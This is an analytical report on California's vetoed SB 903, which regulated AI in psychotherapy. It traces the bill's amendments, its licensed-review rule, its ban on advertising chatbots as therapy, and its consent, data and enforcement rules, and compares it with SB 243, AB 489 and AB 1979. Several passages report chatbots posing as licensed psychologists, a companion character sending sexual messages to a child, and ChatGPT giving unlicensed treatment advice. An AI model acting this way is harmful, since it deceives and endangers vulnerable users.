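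The April version added an outright ban on AI performing triage. It also defined psychotherapeutic communication broadly, to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. In place of the exception for FDA-approved products, it had one for tools consistent with the agency's guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The FDA uses that guidance largely to explain which software it does not intend to regulate. The exception might therefore have covered a wellness app the agency had never examined but not an app it had cleared to treat depression.

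Technology and telehealth companies criticized this version for its effect on tools that clinics already used. In a letter quoted by Senate privacy committee staff, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would effectively prohibit tools such as guided journaling, goal tracking and structured reflection between sessions, even when a clinician remained fully responsible for the client's care. They were probably right, given how broadly the April text defined communication.

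Teladoc found a conflict with Padilla's earlier law, SB 243, which calls for chatbots to notice when a user is suicidal. The April version of SB 903 would have forbidden AI used in therapy from detecting mental states. ATA Action (2026) made the same point, warning that a system might fail to recognise suicidal thoughts and so fail to direct the patient to emergency help. The Medical Board also thought the rule on emotions was unclear and might be unnecessary, according to staff of the Senate business committee.

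Those staff found the bill's wording on triage confusing. One part set conditions for using AI to record or transcribe triage, and another banned AI from assessing patients for triage. The two are compatible, since software can transcribe an interview without judging how ill the patient is, but the staff suggested that Padilla clarify the wording. The Senate passed the April version unchanged in May.

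The June amendments addressed many of these complaints. They removed emotional support and empathy from the definition of psychotherapeutic communication and limited the term to diagnosis and treatment. They also exempted academic and nonprofit research, restored the exception for FDA-approved products, and added a general exemption for any AI tool the FDA had cleared, authorised or approved for its intended use.

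In a joint letter on 9 June, the hospitals and doctors thanked Padilla for the narrower definitions and the research exemption but still opposed the bill. They still thought it would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. ATA Action wrote the same day that clinics would have to overhaul working triage systems and move staff from sicker patients back to sorting new patients. It preferred to remove the triage rules, but proposed as a fallback that AI be allowed to determine urgency with a licensed professional's review and approval.

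In July, Padilla accepted that idea and went further. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments applied the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to all five acts, not only to recommendations, diagnoses and plans. This was the largest concession in the bill's history, because it turned a set of bans into a requirement for supervision. The requirement fits live conversation badly because legislators first wrote it for documents and then extended it to communication, which the bill had until then banned AI from doing without the FDA exception.

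The committee also tightened the bill by deleting its general exemption for FDA tools. Committee staff had pointed out that this exemption "swallows" the specific one for tools that talk to patients, because a cleared product could qualify under the general exemption without meeting the specific one's HIPAA condition.

The July version also introduced a contradiction. Section 4989.83(a) now allowed AI only for administrative and supplementary support, with no exception for the five acts that a professional could approve. On a literal reading, a clinic could not have used AI to draft a diagnosis even if a psychiatrist approved it.

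In mid-August, the California Hospital Association's position was still "oppose unless amended", according to its *Aug 2026 Assembly Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026). On 21 August, the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its rules and amended the bill on the floor, according to LegiScan. The amendment fixed the contradiction in section 4989.83(a) by adding "Except as otherwise provided in Section 4989.84", and added the three uses that needed no prior review.

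Those three uses are close to what opponents had asked for. ATA Action had proposed in June that advising someone to discuss their need for therapy with a qualified professional should not count as determining urgency. The provisions on questionnaires and appointments address the hospitals' and doctors' complaint about screening and scheduling tools, but they allow a screening bot to do much less than the hospitals wanted. ATA Action failed to get the rule on emotions removed, and technology companies did not win an express exemption for journaling apps. By August, though, the bill would have let a clinic use either kind of tool with a professional's approval.

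### A rule about who decides

The hospitals and doctors were right that some of this was already law. The Medical Board of California explains that only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state, but doctors may use AI as a tool if their care meets the usual professional standard. A psychiatrist who let software diagnose patients unchecked would risk discipline under those rules. SB 903 would have made the duty more specific by naming the five acts and requiring a professional to approve each one. A board would then not have had to wait for bad care and prove that it fell below the standard.

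AB 489, on false credentials, and AB 3030, on AI-written messages to patients, mainly regulate what patients are told. A clinic that wanted to send the woman in Fresno an AI-written treatment plan could comply with both laws by adding a disclaimer and avoiding false credentials. Under SB 903, a licensed professional would have had to approve the plan.

SB 1120 is the closest precedent because it also puts a licensed human in charge of a decision, in this case whether an insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 903 would have extended that approach from paying for therapy to providing it. But SB 1120 sets stricter requirements for the decision, since the insurer's reviewer must be competent in the clinical issue and must consider the patient's own history and the treating provider's recommendation. SB 903 had no comparable list, so a psychologist who had never met the woman could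 have approved her plan after reading only the plan. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Padilla, Ben Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers described the bill as requiring "meaningful human oversight", but its text did not include the word "meaningful".

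## The ban on advertising chatbots as therapy

The licensed-review requirement covered the clinical work that AI does, while Section 4989.84(a) would have stopped companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy, even if they made it clear that the chatbot was software. It would not have stopped the chatbots from giving therapy, although Padilla's press releases suggested it would.

### What counted as an offer of therapy

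The enrolled text on GovBuddy forbids any "individual, corporation, or entity" to "advertise or otherwise purport to offer psychotherapy services" provided through a companion chatbot, a term with the same meaning as in SB 243. A company can break this rule just by "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy".

The ban could have applied to almost anyone. SB 243 applies to operators and AB 489 to those who develop or deploy an AI system, but this ban could also have covered an influencer paid to recommend someone else's "AI therapist". Even a licensed psychologist who trained a chatbot on her own books could not have advertised it as therapy, although she could still have offered therapy herself.

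"Purport to offer" is broader than "advertise". A company purports to offer therapy if it presents its product as therapy anywhere, including in the product's name, app-store description or first message to a new user. *Mental health professionals* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes the sponsors' list of "AI Therapists", such as TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and Abby-Your AI Therapist. If these products are companion chatbots, they would probably have needed new names in California.

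Unlike AB 489, the ban could have covered pictures too, because a company can purport to offer something without words. A licensing board could have cited the picture of the fictional psychologist in J.F.'s lawsuit as part of the offer, along with what the character told users.

Under the amended bill, psychotherapy services had to diagnose or treat a disorder, so an advertisement promising to "treat your depression" would offer psychotherapy even without using the word, but one promising calmer evenings would not. The California State Senate's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2026), as Padilla introduced it, also counted services to "improve" a person's condition, which would have put more wellness products at risk. The June amendments removed "improve."

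The bill did not define "therapist" or "therapy". The ban's second sentence only gives examples of purporting to offer psychotherapy, so a chatbot that calls itself a speech therapist for stroke patients would not have been covered. A chatbot that calls itself a "therapist for everyday stress" probably would have been, even though stress is not a disorder, because under that sentence, claiming to be a therapist is enough.

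Cognitive behavioural therapy is a harder case because "therapy" is part of the treatment's name. A company that advertised its companion chatbot as offering "exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy" could argue that it was describing where the exercises came from, as a self-help book might. Advertising "cognitive behavioural therapy on your phone" would be a claim to provide the therapy itself.

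Read alone, the first sentence has a loophole. It applies when psychotherapy is provided through a companion chatbot, so a company whose "therapist" only made small talk could argue that the rule did not apply. The second sentence mostly closes the loophole because it covers the claim whether or not it is true.

A telehealth company could still have advertised therapy with its human clinicians and given clients a companion chatbot to use between sessions. It would have risked breaching the ban if it told clients that the chatbot could provide therapy in a clinician's place at night.

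The ban had no exception for FDA-cleared products. Suppose the FDA cleared a chatbot to treat depression, and the chatbot also met the definition of a companion. Under the licensed-review requirement, a clinic could have let it talk to clients without a professional's approval, but neither the clinic nor the maker could have advertised it as a treatment for depression.

The June version's general exemption for FDA-cleared tools avoided this problem. The Assembly privacy committee's staff did not mention advertising when they explained why the exemption should be removed, so the effect on advertising was probably unintended.

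### How the ban became narrower

Padilla began with a much broader ban, which he copied almost word for word from the Illinois act. The table shows how it changed:

| Version (2026) | Banned acts | Services covered | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Providing, advertising or otherwise offering | Therapy or psychotherapy by any means | A licensed professional conducts the services |
| April | Providing, advertising or otherwise offering | Psychotherapy by any means | A licensed professional conducts the services |
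| June | Advertising or otherwise purporting to offer | Psychotherapy through companion chatbots, which the bill did not define | Tools the FDA had cleared, authorised or approved |
| July and August | Advertising or otherwise purporting to offer | Psychotherapy through companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them | None for FDA-cleared tools |

The April ban targeted people and companies "providing 'therapy' without an actual trained professional involved", according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026). It would have applied to therapy apps of any design, even if a company called the therapy something else.

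The June amendments removed the word "provide" and limited the ban to companion chatbots. They also made the ban stricter in one respect by dropping the exception for services that a licensed professional conducts. Under the enrolled text, a clinic could not have advertised its companion chatbot's services as therapy even if a psychologist had approved every message the chatbot sent.

Padilla may have narrowed the ban to answer an objection from hospitals and doctors that unlicensed therapy was already illegal. The April version largely repeated the licensing laws and added AI to them. The narrower ban, on claims about companion chatbots, added more to existing law.

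Several descriptions of the bill did not reflect this change. In May, when the April version passed the Senate, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* said the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. That was a fair summary at the time. Padilla's August release on final passage repeated it, nearly three months after "provide" was removed from the ban. Further down, the release described the ban more accurately, as one on offering or advertising therapy that a companion chatbot provides.

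Others made similar mistakes. In a letter that the Assembly privacy committee printed in July, the psychologists' and family therapists' associations still described the April version of the ban, including its exception for licensed professionals. The Medical Board of California's *Mental Health Professionals* (2026), written about the July version, correctly calls the clause a ban on advertising in its opening summary, but later gives the wording as "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer". The news article *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots in mental health treatment* (So, 2026) was more accurate, reporting that the bill would stop companies from marketing chatbots as therapists.

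Padilla's release was partly right about the bill as a whole, because the licensed-review requirement would have limited what AI could do in clinics and probably in apps built to treat a disorder. But anyone who read only the release's first paragraph could easily have thought that SB 903 would ban AI therapy outright.

Some other states went further. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Mental Health Professionals* (2026), a Nevada law in force since July 2025 forbids AI providers to represent that a system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care. It also forbids them to program a system to do a mental health professional's work, so a company can't comply just by changing its advertisements. A Pennsylvania bill would similarly have banned both making such claims and providing the therapy.

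### Therapy under another name

The chatbot in Fresno never called itself a therapist, and the company had not offered the woman psychotherapy in its advertising or elsewhere. The ban probably would not have applied, leaving only the licensed-review requirement, which might not have applied either.

Legislators removed "provide" from the ban, which is a good reason not to read "purport to offer" as covering any chatbot that does therapy. That reading would put "provide" back. A licensing board could still have argued that the conversation was itself an offer. If psychotherapy means diagnosing or treating a disorder, a chatbot that tells someone she has depression and offers to help her with it arguably purports to offer psychotherapy.

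Companies could then have complied easily by removing words like "therapist" and adding a notice that the chatbot does not provide therapy, without changing its replies. A notice that "this is not therapy" would have been a better defence than a notice that the therapist is AI, because it denies the claim that the bill prohibited. But it would not have helped much if the company's advertisements promised to cure depression.

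New labels could still have done some good. Someone with severe depression who searches an app store for a therapist might stop looking after choosing an "AI therapist" but keep looking after finding only a "supportive companion". Joy Alafia, head of the family therapists' association, said in Padilla's May release that the bill was partly meant to keep vulnerable people from "being misled into believing AI chatbots are qualified mental health providers". The ban fits that aim well, but it does little for people like the woman in Fresno, who was not looking for a therapist and drifted into treatment with a chatbot she already used.

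The ban covered only companion chatbots that claimed to provide therapy, and it is also unclear how many products fit that description. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Mental health professionals* (2026) divides the market into scripted apps such as Woebot and Wysa, which address mental health but make no medical claims, and generative companions such as Replika, which do not claim to address mental health. If that is right, the ban would have had little effect on the best-known products of either kind. It would mainly have affected newer services that openly sell an AI therapist, and characters such as the "Psychologist" on Character.AI.

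### Five chatbots under three laws

The table applies the 2025 laws and SB 903's advertising ban to five examples. The first three are companion chatbots with no human clinician involved. The fourth is a fixed programme of lessons that its maker advertises as "AI therapy for depression". The licensed-review requirement could have applied even where the advertising ban did not.

| Example | SB 243 | AB 489 | SB 903's advertising ban |
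|---|---|---|---|
| A character that claims a psychologist's licence | Allows the claim, but requires an AI notice if a reasonable person would think it human | Breach | Very probably a breach |
| "I am an AI therapist, not a human" | Allows the claim | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A "wellness coach for stress" | Allows the claim | No breach | Probably no breach |
| A structured therapy app with no companion features | Does not apply | Probably no breach | No breach |
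| A general assistant that tells a user it can be their therapist | Allows the claim, if the law applies at all | Probably no breach | Uncertain |

Opponents' argument that SB 903 was redundant was strongest in the first example, because AB 489 already prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be a licensed psychologist. The only doubt is whether SB 903 would have covered that claim too, since the bill's second sentence does not use the word "psychologist" and some psychologists do research and never treat anyone. But a character that claims the licence and then asks about a user's depression is plainly offering treatment.

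The wellness coach probably doesn't violate any of the three laws. "Coach" is not a protected title, and offering to help with stress is not offering to treat a disorder. That would change if the company advertised the coach for panic disorder or let it introduce itself as a therapist.

The company might also point to SB 903's exemption for public self-help materials, but the exemption covered only materials that "do not purport to offer psychotherapy services". Since June, the advertising ban had used nearly the same phrase, so a product that broke the ban by purporting to offer psychotherapy could not have qualified for the exemption.

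The exemption could still have mattered for the licensed-review requirement. If a chatbot counts as self-help material, which is debatable, a company that avoided the word "therapy", for example by calling its product a coach, would have escaped the advertising ban and perhaps also the need for professional approval.

The June amendments narrowed the ban, as the structured app shows. The app teaches a set programme, has no character and does not build a relationship with the user, so it is probably not a companion chatbot. The April text would have barred its maker from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducted it, but the enrolled text would have let the maker keep the slogan. AB 489 would probably not have prohibited the slogan either, unless it used a protected word such as "psychotherapy".

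Treating these apps more leniently makes some sense. The Senate floor staff noted that trained professionals often help design scripted apps, whose built-in protocols limit replies to verified ones. But the advertising ban did not depend on whether a clinician had checked the product, so a company could have advertised a badly written programme of lessons as therapy, though not a carefully tested companion chatbot.

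The ban is hardest to apply to a general assistant. Suppose a user writes that she can't afford a therapist, and the assistant replies that it can be her therapist, though its maker has never advertised it for mental health. The ban would apply only if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot and its reply counts as a claim by the company. The assistant may well count as a companion chatbot if it remembers its users.

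There are good arguments on both sides of the second point. The Assembly privacy committee's staff summarised the ban as including "the companion chatbot claiming it is a therapist", so they evidently thought a chatbot's own words could break it. The January and April versions covered only offers "to the public", and the enrolled text dropped those words, which makes it easier to argue that the ban covered a message to one person. The argument against is that AB 489 expressly covers an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, while SB 903's ban did not, even though its drafters could have copied AB 489's wording.

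Role-play would have made this harder still. A trainee counsellor might ask the assistant to play a therapist to see how an experienced one handles a silent client. SB 903 exempted AI "used solely for training or simulation purposes", but a general assistant has many other uses, so it might not have qualified. A sensible board would have considered how the assistant was used in that conversation and taken no action against the company. To be safe, companies would probably have trained their assistants to say that they are not therapists but are happy to listen.

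### When everyone knows it is AI

SB 903 would have changed the law most in the "AI therapist, not a human" example. Under AB 489, the company would probably win, but only after an argument about what "therapist" implies. Under SB 903, a company that claimed its companion chatbot was a therapist would have broken the rule even if it had never implied a licence and every user knew that the therapist was software.

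The hospitals' and doctors' associations argued in their letter to the Assembly privacy committee that existing law already covered this too, because the licensing laws forbid unlicensed people to advertise a licensed service as well as to provide it. They had a point, since according to the Assembly and Senate staff's summaries of those laws, nobody may advertise clinical counselling without a licence, and it is an offence to advertise treatment of a mental condition without one.

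The company could answer that it only advertises software. A court might reject that argument, but a board would have to win the dispute before it could stop the advertisement. Under SB 903, a board would have had to show only that the product was a companion chatbot and that the company had called it a therapist. The bill would therefore have helped boards, but less than Padilla's releases implied.

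The harder objection is that such an advertisement may be true. SB 903's definition of psychotherapy did not require a human to provide it, and the ban referred to psychotherapy provided through companion chatbots, so the drafters evidently accepted that this was possible. If a chatbot did treat depression, the bill would have forbidden its maker to tell customers so.

The sponsors would probably not have agreed that the claim could be true. In Padilla's August release, Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association said that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that psychotherapy requires. On that view, the term "AI therapist" is misleading even if the company describes the software honestly. That view of therapy is reasonable, but the legislators wrote a different definition.

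A ban on truthful advertising could raise a free-speech question. Neither privacy committee's analysis discusses that question, and the opponents' letters quoted in the analyses focus mainly on clinical tools, vague definitions and overlap with existing law. The FDA-cleared chatbot would have been the hardest case for the state to defend, because the FDA would already have examined the evidence for the claim that California was forbidding.

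Requiring disclosure would have restricted companies less than a ban. Another 2026 California bill, SB 1146 by Senator Gonzalez, took that approach to health product advertisements in which AI-generated or altered people appear as health care providers. As the Senate privacy committee's staff described the bill in April, companies could still run these advertisements if they included a disclosure. But a disclosure that the therapist is AI would change nothing for the "AI therapist, not a human", because the company already discloses this.

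## Consent, therapy data and enforcement

SB 903 also had rules for therapists who used AI to record or transcribe sessions. The Assembly privacy committee's staff cited a survey in which over a quarter of psychiatrists used AI to help with clinical notes, more than used it for anything else. The bill would have required the client's consent first, but it did less to protect the resulting data. It left enforcement to licensing boards, which mostly deal with licence holders.

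### Consent to recording

Suppose the woman in Fresno finds a human therapist who wants to use an AI tool to record their sessions and draft the notes. Under the enrolled text on GovBuddy, the therapist would first have had to tell her, aloud or in writing, that the tool used AI and its specific purpose, and then get her consent. "Writing a summary for your file" would have been specific enough, but "improving your care" would probably have been too vague. The same rule applied to AI that recorded or transcribed a screening interview.

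The bill defined consent as "a clear, explicit affirmative act" that communicated express, informed and voluntary agreement. Clients could consent verbally and could revoke their consent, but it had to be documented in the record. Agreement obtained by deception did not count, nor did hovering over, muting, pausing or closing something on a screen. For example, a client would not consent to an AI note-taker by closing a banner about it at the start of a video session.

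Accepting general terms of use did not count as consent if the document described AI alongside information unrelated to medical privacy. New clients often sign a packet of forms before their first session. A sentence in that packet about using AI to record sessions, placed between the cancellation fee and the parking rules, would not have been enough, because a client could sign the packet to get treatment without noticing it. A separate form about the privacy of her records could have included that sentence.

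A client who refused the use of AI would not have surrendered "any of their rights to care", so a health plan that owed her therapy could not have withheld it for that reason. But the clause only preserved rights she already had, and did not clearly oblige a therapist in private practice to take on a client who refused to be recorded. The bill also had no rule on existing recordings if a client later withdrew consent.

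Staff of the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences read the July text of SB 903 as requiring consent only for recording and transcribing with AI, and the enrolled text supports that reading. A therapist who typed up her own recollections and had AI turn them into progress notes would not have needed the client's permission. Some descriptions of the consent rule were too broad. The bill's official digest describes it as covering AI that triages or screens people, but the operative text covered only AI that records or transcribes the triage or screening. The psychologists' and family therapists' associations told the Assembly privacy committee that clients would have to consent to any administrative or supplementary use of AI.

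The board also wanted consent to be in writing, to prevent disputes and give investigators something they could verify. Padilla's statement to the Assembly committee mentioned "clear written disclosure", but the bill never required either the disclosure or the consent to be in writing. A therapist's own note that the client agreed is weak evidence if the client later denies agreeing.

### What recording law already required

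California already makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, and anyone recorded illegally can sue. A therapist could not legally have recorded the woman in secret, with or without AI. The Medical Board of California noted that doctors who record patients may be subject to other privacy laws, although the state's medical practice law does not require them to tell patients that they use AI.

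SB 903 would have set a stricter standard for consent than ordinary recording law, under which someone who hears that a call is being recorded and keeps talking has usually consented. Continuing a session after such a notice would not have been enough under the bill. The bill also expressly covered transcription, which would have prevented a dispute over whether it applied to software that turns speech into text without keeping the audio.

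The Board of Behavioral Sciences had received a few complaints about AI in therapy during the previous year, and SB 903 would have addressed them only in part. One therapist had allegedly used AI to write notes after the complainant declined to consent. The bill's consent rule would have applied only if the tool had recorded or transcribed the session. Another had accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI system, which is a matter for privacy law. A third complaint concerned a therapist who used AI to guide interactions with a client during a session. Under the bill, the therapist would have had to approve the AI's clinical recommendations but would not have had to tell the client about them.

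### The data clause

The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) generally bars health care providers, health plans and their contractors from sharing medical information without the patient's written authorisation. The Senate privacy committee's staff explained that outpatient psychotherapy records have extra protection. Even someone legally allowed to receive them must usually send the provider and the patient a signed request. The request must say what information is sought, how it will be used and how long the recipient will keep it, and include a promise to destroy it afterwards. Breaking these rules is a misdemeanour if the patient suffers economic loss or personal injury.

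SB 903's data clause had two sentences. The first required the use of AI in therapy records to comply with the CMIA, which already bound therapists. The second forbade companies to share, sell or store data from psychotherapy, or train their models on it, "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law", so it prohibited only what another law already prohibited.

The April version was much stricter and banned sharing, selling, storing or training on any therapy data. Read literally, it would have stopped a software company from storing a therapist's notes, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. The June version added the reference to other laws, which solved the storage problem but left the clause with little effect of its own. The Medical Board's August analysis still described the April ban.

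The CMIA probably already prohibits a company that sells a therapy app from using transcripts of its users' sessions to train an unrelated commercial model. According to the Medical Board, the CMIA also covers businesses that offer software to consumers, including mobile apps. They may not intentionally share, sell or otherwise use medical information for purposes unnecessary to the patient's care, unless the patient expressly authorises it or the law allows it. Training an unrelated model is very hard to describe as necessary to anyone's care.

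If the company first removed everything that could identify the clients, privacy law might well allow the training, and SB 903 would too. The April version of the bill would have banned it, and that ban was the main protection clients lost when legislators narrowed the clause.

The clause was mostly a reminder of existing law, but it would have affected enforcement. A therapy company that broke the CMIA or the federal health privacy law would also have broken SB 903, so a licensing board could have asked a court to stop it. The clause's first sentence might also have extended the CMIA's standards to a company that handled therapy records but fell outside the CMIA.

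It would have done even less for the woman's earlier conversations with her chatbot at home. The second sentence covered only data "obtained from psychotherapy", and the chatbot's maker would deny having provided any. Whether the CMIA protects such conversations depends on its own definitions, which SB 903 did not change. (AB 1979, which Newsom did sign, amends the CMIA directly.)

### Therapists and their employers

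A therapist who chose her own AI tool would have been responsible for how she used it. The bill required licensed professionals to ensure that they and anyone they supervised used AI in a clinically appropriate way and followed the bill's rules. A supervisor could therefore have been held responsible if a trainee approved AI-generated diagnoses without reading them.

Many therapists have no say in which software they use. An employer or contracting organisation that required or authorised the AI had to ensure that it was deployed lawfully and direct its therapists to use it lawfully. Both duties would have applied even to a clinic that only permitted a note-taking tool.

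Legislators changed how the bill divided this responsibility. The June version made professionals responsible for a tool's compliance only if no employer had selected, provided, directed or mandated its use, although they always had to use it in a clinically appropriate way. The July amendments made them responsible for complying with the bill regardless of who had chosen the tool. The August amendments added a defence. A board could not discipline professionals under SB 903 for a violation that resulted "solely" from a part of the tool outside their control if their employer had "expressly or effectively required" them to use it.

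For example, a health system might make its therapists use intake software that ranks new patients and sends them waiting-list letters before any therapist can open their files. The ranking would break the licensed-review requirement, but a therapist who could not prevent it would have a good defence. She would lose that defence if the software held the letters for her approval and she clicked "approve all" without looking, because the violation would be partly her own doing. She would also lose it if the health system had made the software optional. A clinic that called its AI optional but built it into the only records system available would probably still have "effectively required" it.

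The defence applied only to enforcement under SB 903. A board could still have investigated the therapist under its general rules on negligence.

In the intake example, responsibility would then pass from the therapist to the health system. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses therapists, not hospitals, and its staff wrote that it was "unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers".

### Acting against a company with no licence

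A technology company that advertised an "AI therapist" would have presented a similar problem, because it would have no licence to suspend and it might be unclear which board should act. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had warned in May that a chatbot offering therapy without claiming a particular profession could fall under its jurisdiction or that of the Board of Psychology, the Medical Board or the Board of Registered Nursing. The enrolled text let the Director of Consumer Affairs or a designee choose the board when jurisdiction was unclear.

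That board could have investigated and asked a court for an injunction or restraining order. If the company ignored the order, a judge could have held it in contempt.

The bill set no fine of its own because the April version had dropped the original civil penalties and left enforcement to the boards. The Board of Behavioral Sciences could still have tried to use its existing fines for unlicensed practice, but it would have had to show that a software company can count as practising therapy without a licence. A specific law on AI should have let the board avoid that uncertain question.

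The Attorney General might have had an easier route to enforcement. A staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *Agenda* (2026) quotes his January 2025 advisory on AI in health care. The advisory warned that using AI to make treatment decisions could violate the state's ban on the practice of medicine by corporations, and could also be an unlawful or unfair business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. That law lets public prosecutors treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and seek civil penalties for it. They could probably have enforced SB 903 this way, since it did not limit other remedies, and they can probably enforce AB 489 the same way.

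It is unclear whether anyone could have faced criminal charges. According to its digest, the bill expanded existing crimes, but nothing in the new chapter made breaking its rules a crime. The digest may be referring to the misdemeanour in the CMIA.

### What the boards expected to spend

The Board of Behavioral Sciences estimated that SB 903 could increase complaints about its licence holders by 5%, or 150 a year, and asked for one permanent half-time analyst to handle them. It could not fully estimate the cost of complaints about employers or of cases where jurisdiction was uncertain. The Medical Board expected minor costs that it could absorb, but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction.

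Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee described the cost to the boards as unknown but potentially significant. It would depend on how many complaints the boards received and how much investigation those complaints needed. The boards might also have a one-time cost for writing regulations.

These estimates suggest that the boards were preparing mainly for complaints about therapists. A half-time analyst can deal with a therapist who recorded a client without permission, but suing a company with OpenAI's resources takes far more work. The Medical Board's warning is especially important because an injunction was the only remedy against companies that SB 903 itself spelled out, and a board with a limited budget might have found it hard to justify seeking one.

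### Remedies under the three laws

The table compares the remedies that each law provides or expressly preserves. It leaves out general laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

| Law | Who can act | Against whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Anyone who suffers actual harm from a violation | Operators of companion chatbots | An injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
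| AB 489 | The appropriate licensing board | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI | An injunction and the profession's existing penalties, with each prohibited term counted separately |
| SB 903 (vetoed) | The appropriate licensing board or enforcement agency | Licensed professionals, their employers, and other people and companies | An injunction, discipline of licence holders and other existing remedies, but no new fine |

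SB 903 covered the widest range of people, but it gave clients no right to sue. If a clinic recorded a client's sessions without consent, the client could complain to a board and perhaps sue under the older recording law. A client who received bad treatment from an "AI therapist" would need a claim such as negligence, although the client's lawyer could have cited the breach of SB 903 as evidence.

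SB 243's duties are narrower than SB 903's, but an injured user can sue without waiting for a government body to decide that the case is worth the money. A company that expects lawsuits from its users, perhaps thousands of them, has more reason to comply than one that expects a letter from a licensing board. If Padilla's main aim was to change the behaviour of technology companies, the lack of a private right of action was probably SB 903's biggest weakness.

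### Lawsuits and board actions since January 2026

At least one lawsuit appears to rely on SB 243. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a California mother, Nadeze Connelly, had sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the companion app PolyBuzz, in Los Angeles that week. She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, where a character posing as a classmate sent the girl sexual messages. The suit alleges negligence, product liability and a violation of California's chatbot law, which is almost certainly SB 243 because SB 1119's protections for children do not begin until July 2027. Neither company had commented when the article appeared.

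The case could test several of SB 243's weak points. The duties to minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age. The girl allegedly indicated in an early chat that she was under 13, so a court may have to decide whether telling the chatbot counts as telling the company. Google allegedly had other evidence of her age, since her YouTube account was associated with a child under 13, but Google does not run PolyBuzz. Connelly's lawyers might argue that offering the app in its store makes Google an operator too.

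SB 243 covers written sexual content only weakly, which may also be a problem for Connelly because the character allegedly described sexual acts in writing. The claim may be stronger if the company knew the user was a minor and didn't tell her she was talking to AI.

Another suit, closer to SB 903's subject, claims that ChatGPT violated state law when it gave treatment advice to a man with mental health problems, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. A complaint about unlicensed advice fits the older licensing laws better than AB 489, which concerns false credentials and gives users no right to sue. This suit and the one over the death of the woman with epilepsy could help settle whether those older laws apply to software.

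California has also sued OpenAI, in a case that arose from cybersecurity incidents and not from what chatbots tell people about their mental health. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the November lawsuit, which alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit shows that the Attorney General is willing to take action against a large AI company, which no licensing board is yet known to have done under AB 489.

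Neither the Board of Behavioral Sciences nor the Medical Board mentioned any action under AB 489 in its August analysis of SB 903. This is only weak evidence that they had taken none, since neither analysis was a report on enforcement. But the three AI complaints that the Board of Behavioral Sciences described were all about human therapists, not chatbots.

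## The veto and the law signed the same day

On 30 September 2026, Newsom vetoed SB 903 and signed AB 1979, Assemblymember Mia Bonta's law on AI in health facilities and medical offices. AB 1979 will make it hard for a clinic to leave therapy to a chatbot, but it sets no clinical rules for companies that sell therapy chatbots to the public.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected to the breadth of SB 903's restrictions, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), which summarises his veto message. One of his objections was that professionals would have to approve routine screening decisions directly. He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

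Bihorac's short summary does not mention the advertising ban, the consent rule or the data clause, so it does not show whether Newsom objected to any of them. Either way, he could not have kept them while vetoing the rest, because a California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must otherwise sign or veto all of it.

The screening objection has some merit. A professional would have had to approve every decision about urgency, even one to leave a mildly anxious patient in the ordinary queue. If a clinic takes 60 new patients a week and a psychologist spends three minutes checking each decision, that adds up to three hours a week, or about three therapy sessions.

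But deciding which cases are routine is also a clinical judgment. If the software makes it and nobody checks, the clinic may never find out that the software put a suicidal patient in the ordinary queue. Checking a random sample of the cases marked routine would be a reasonable compromise. SB 903 did not clearly allow that, although the licensing boards might have permitted it by regulation.

The California Hospital Association had made a similar complaint about screening tools. Newsom had also rejected a licensed-review rule in 2024, when he vetoed SB 636. The bill would have required private employers to use California-licensed professionals to review treatment in workers' compensation cases. In his veto message, he cited a lack of data justifying the change (California State Senate, 2024).

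Neither Padilla nor any of SB 903's four sponsors is known to have replied publicly to the veto.

### What AB 1979 requires of clinics

The final text of AB 1979, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), sets no start date and has no urgency clause, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly's last vote on it was 66 to 10, compared with 74 to 1 for SB 903, which Newsom vetoed.

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. Its president, Sandy Reding, said in a National Nurses United press release that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients, and that their employers now wanted machines to overrule them.

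The law's first rule requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI software informs a patient's care. The rule covers any AI that helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it should cover an intake tool that ranks patients by urgency.

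AB 1979 requires a clinic to give its psychologist the "ability" to move a patient up the list, but it doesn't require the psychologist to look at the list. SB 903 would have required someone to approve the list.

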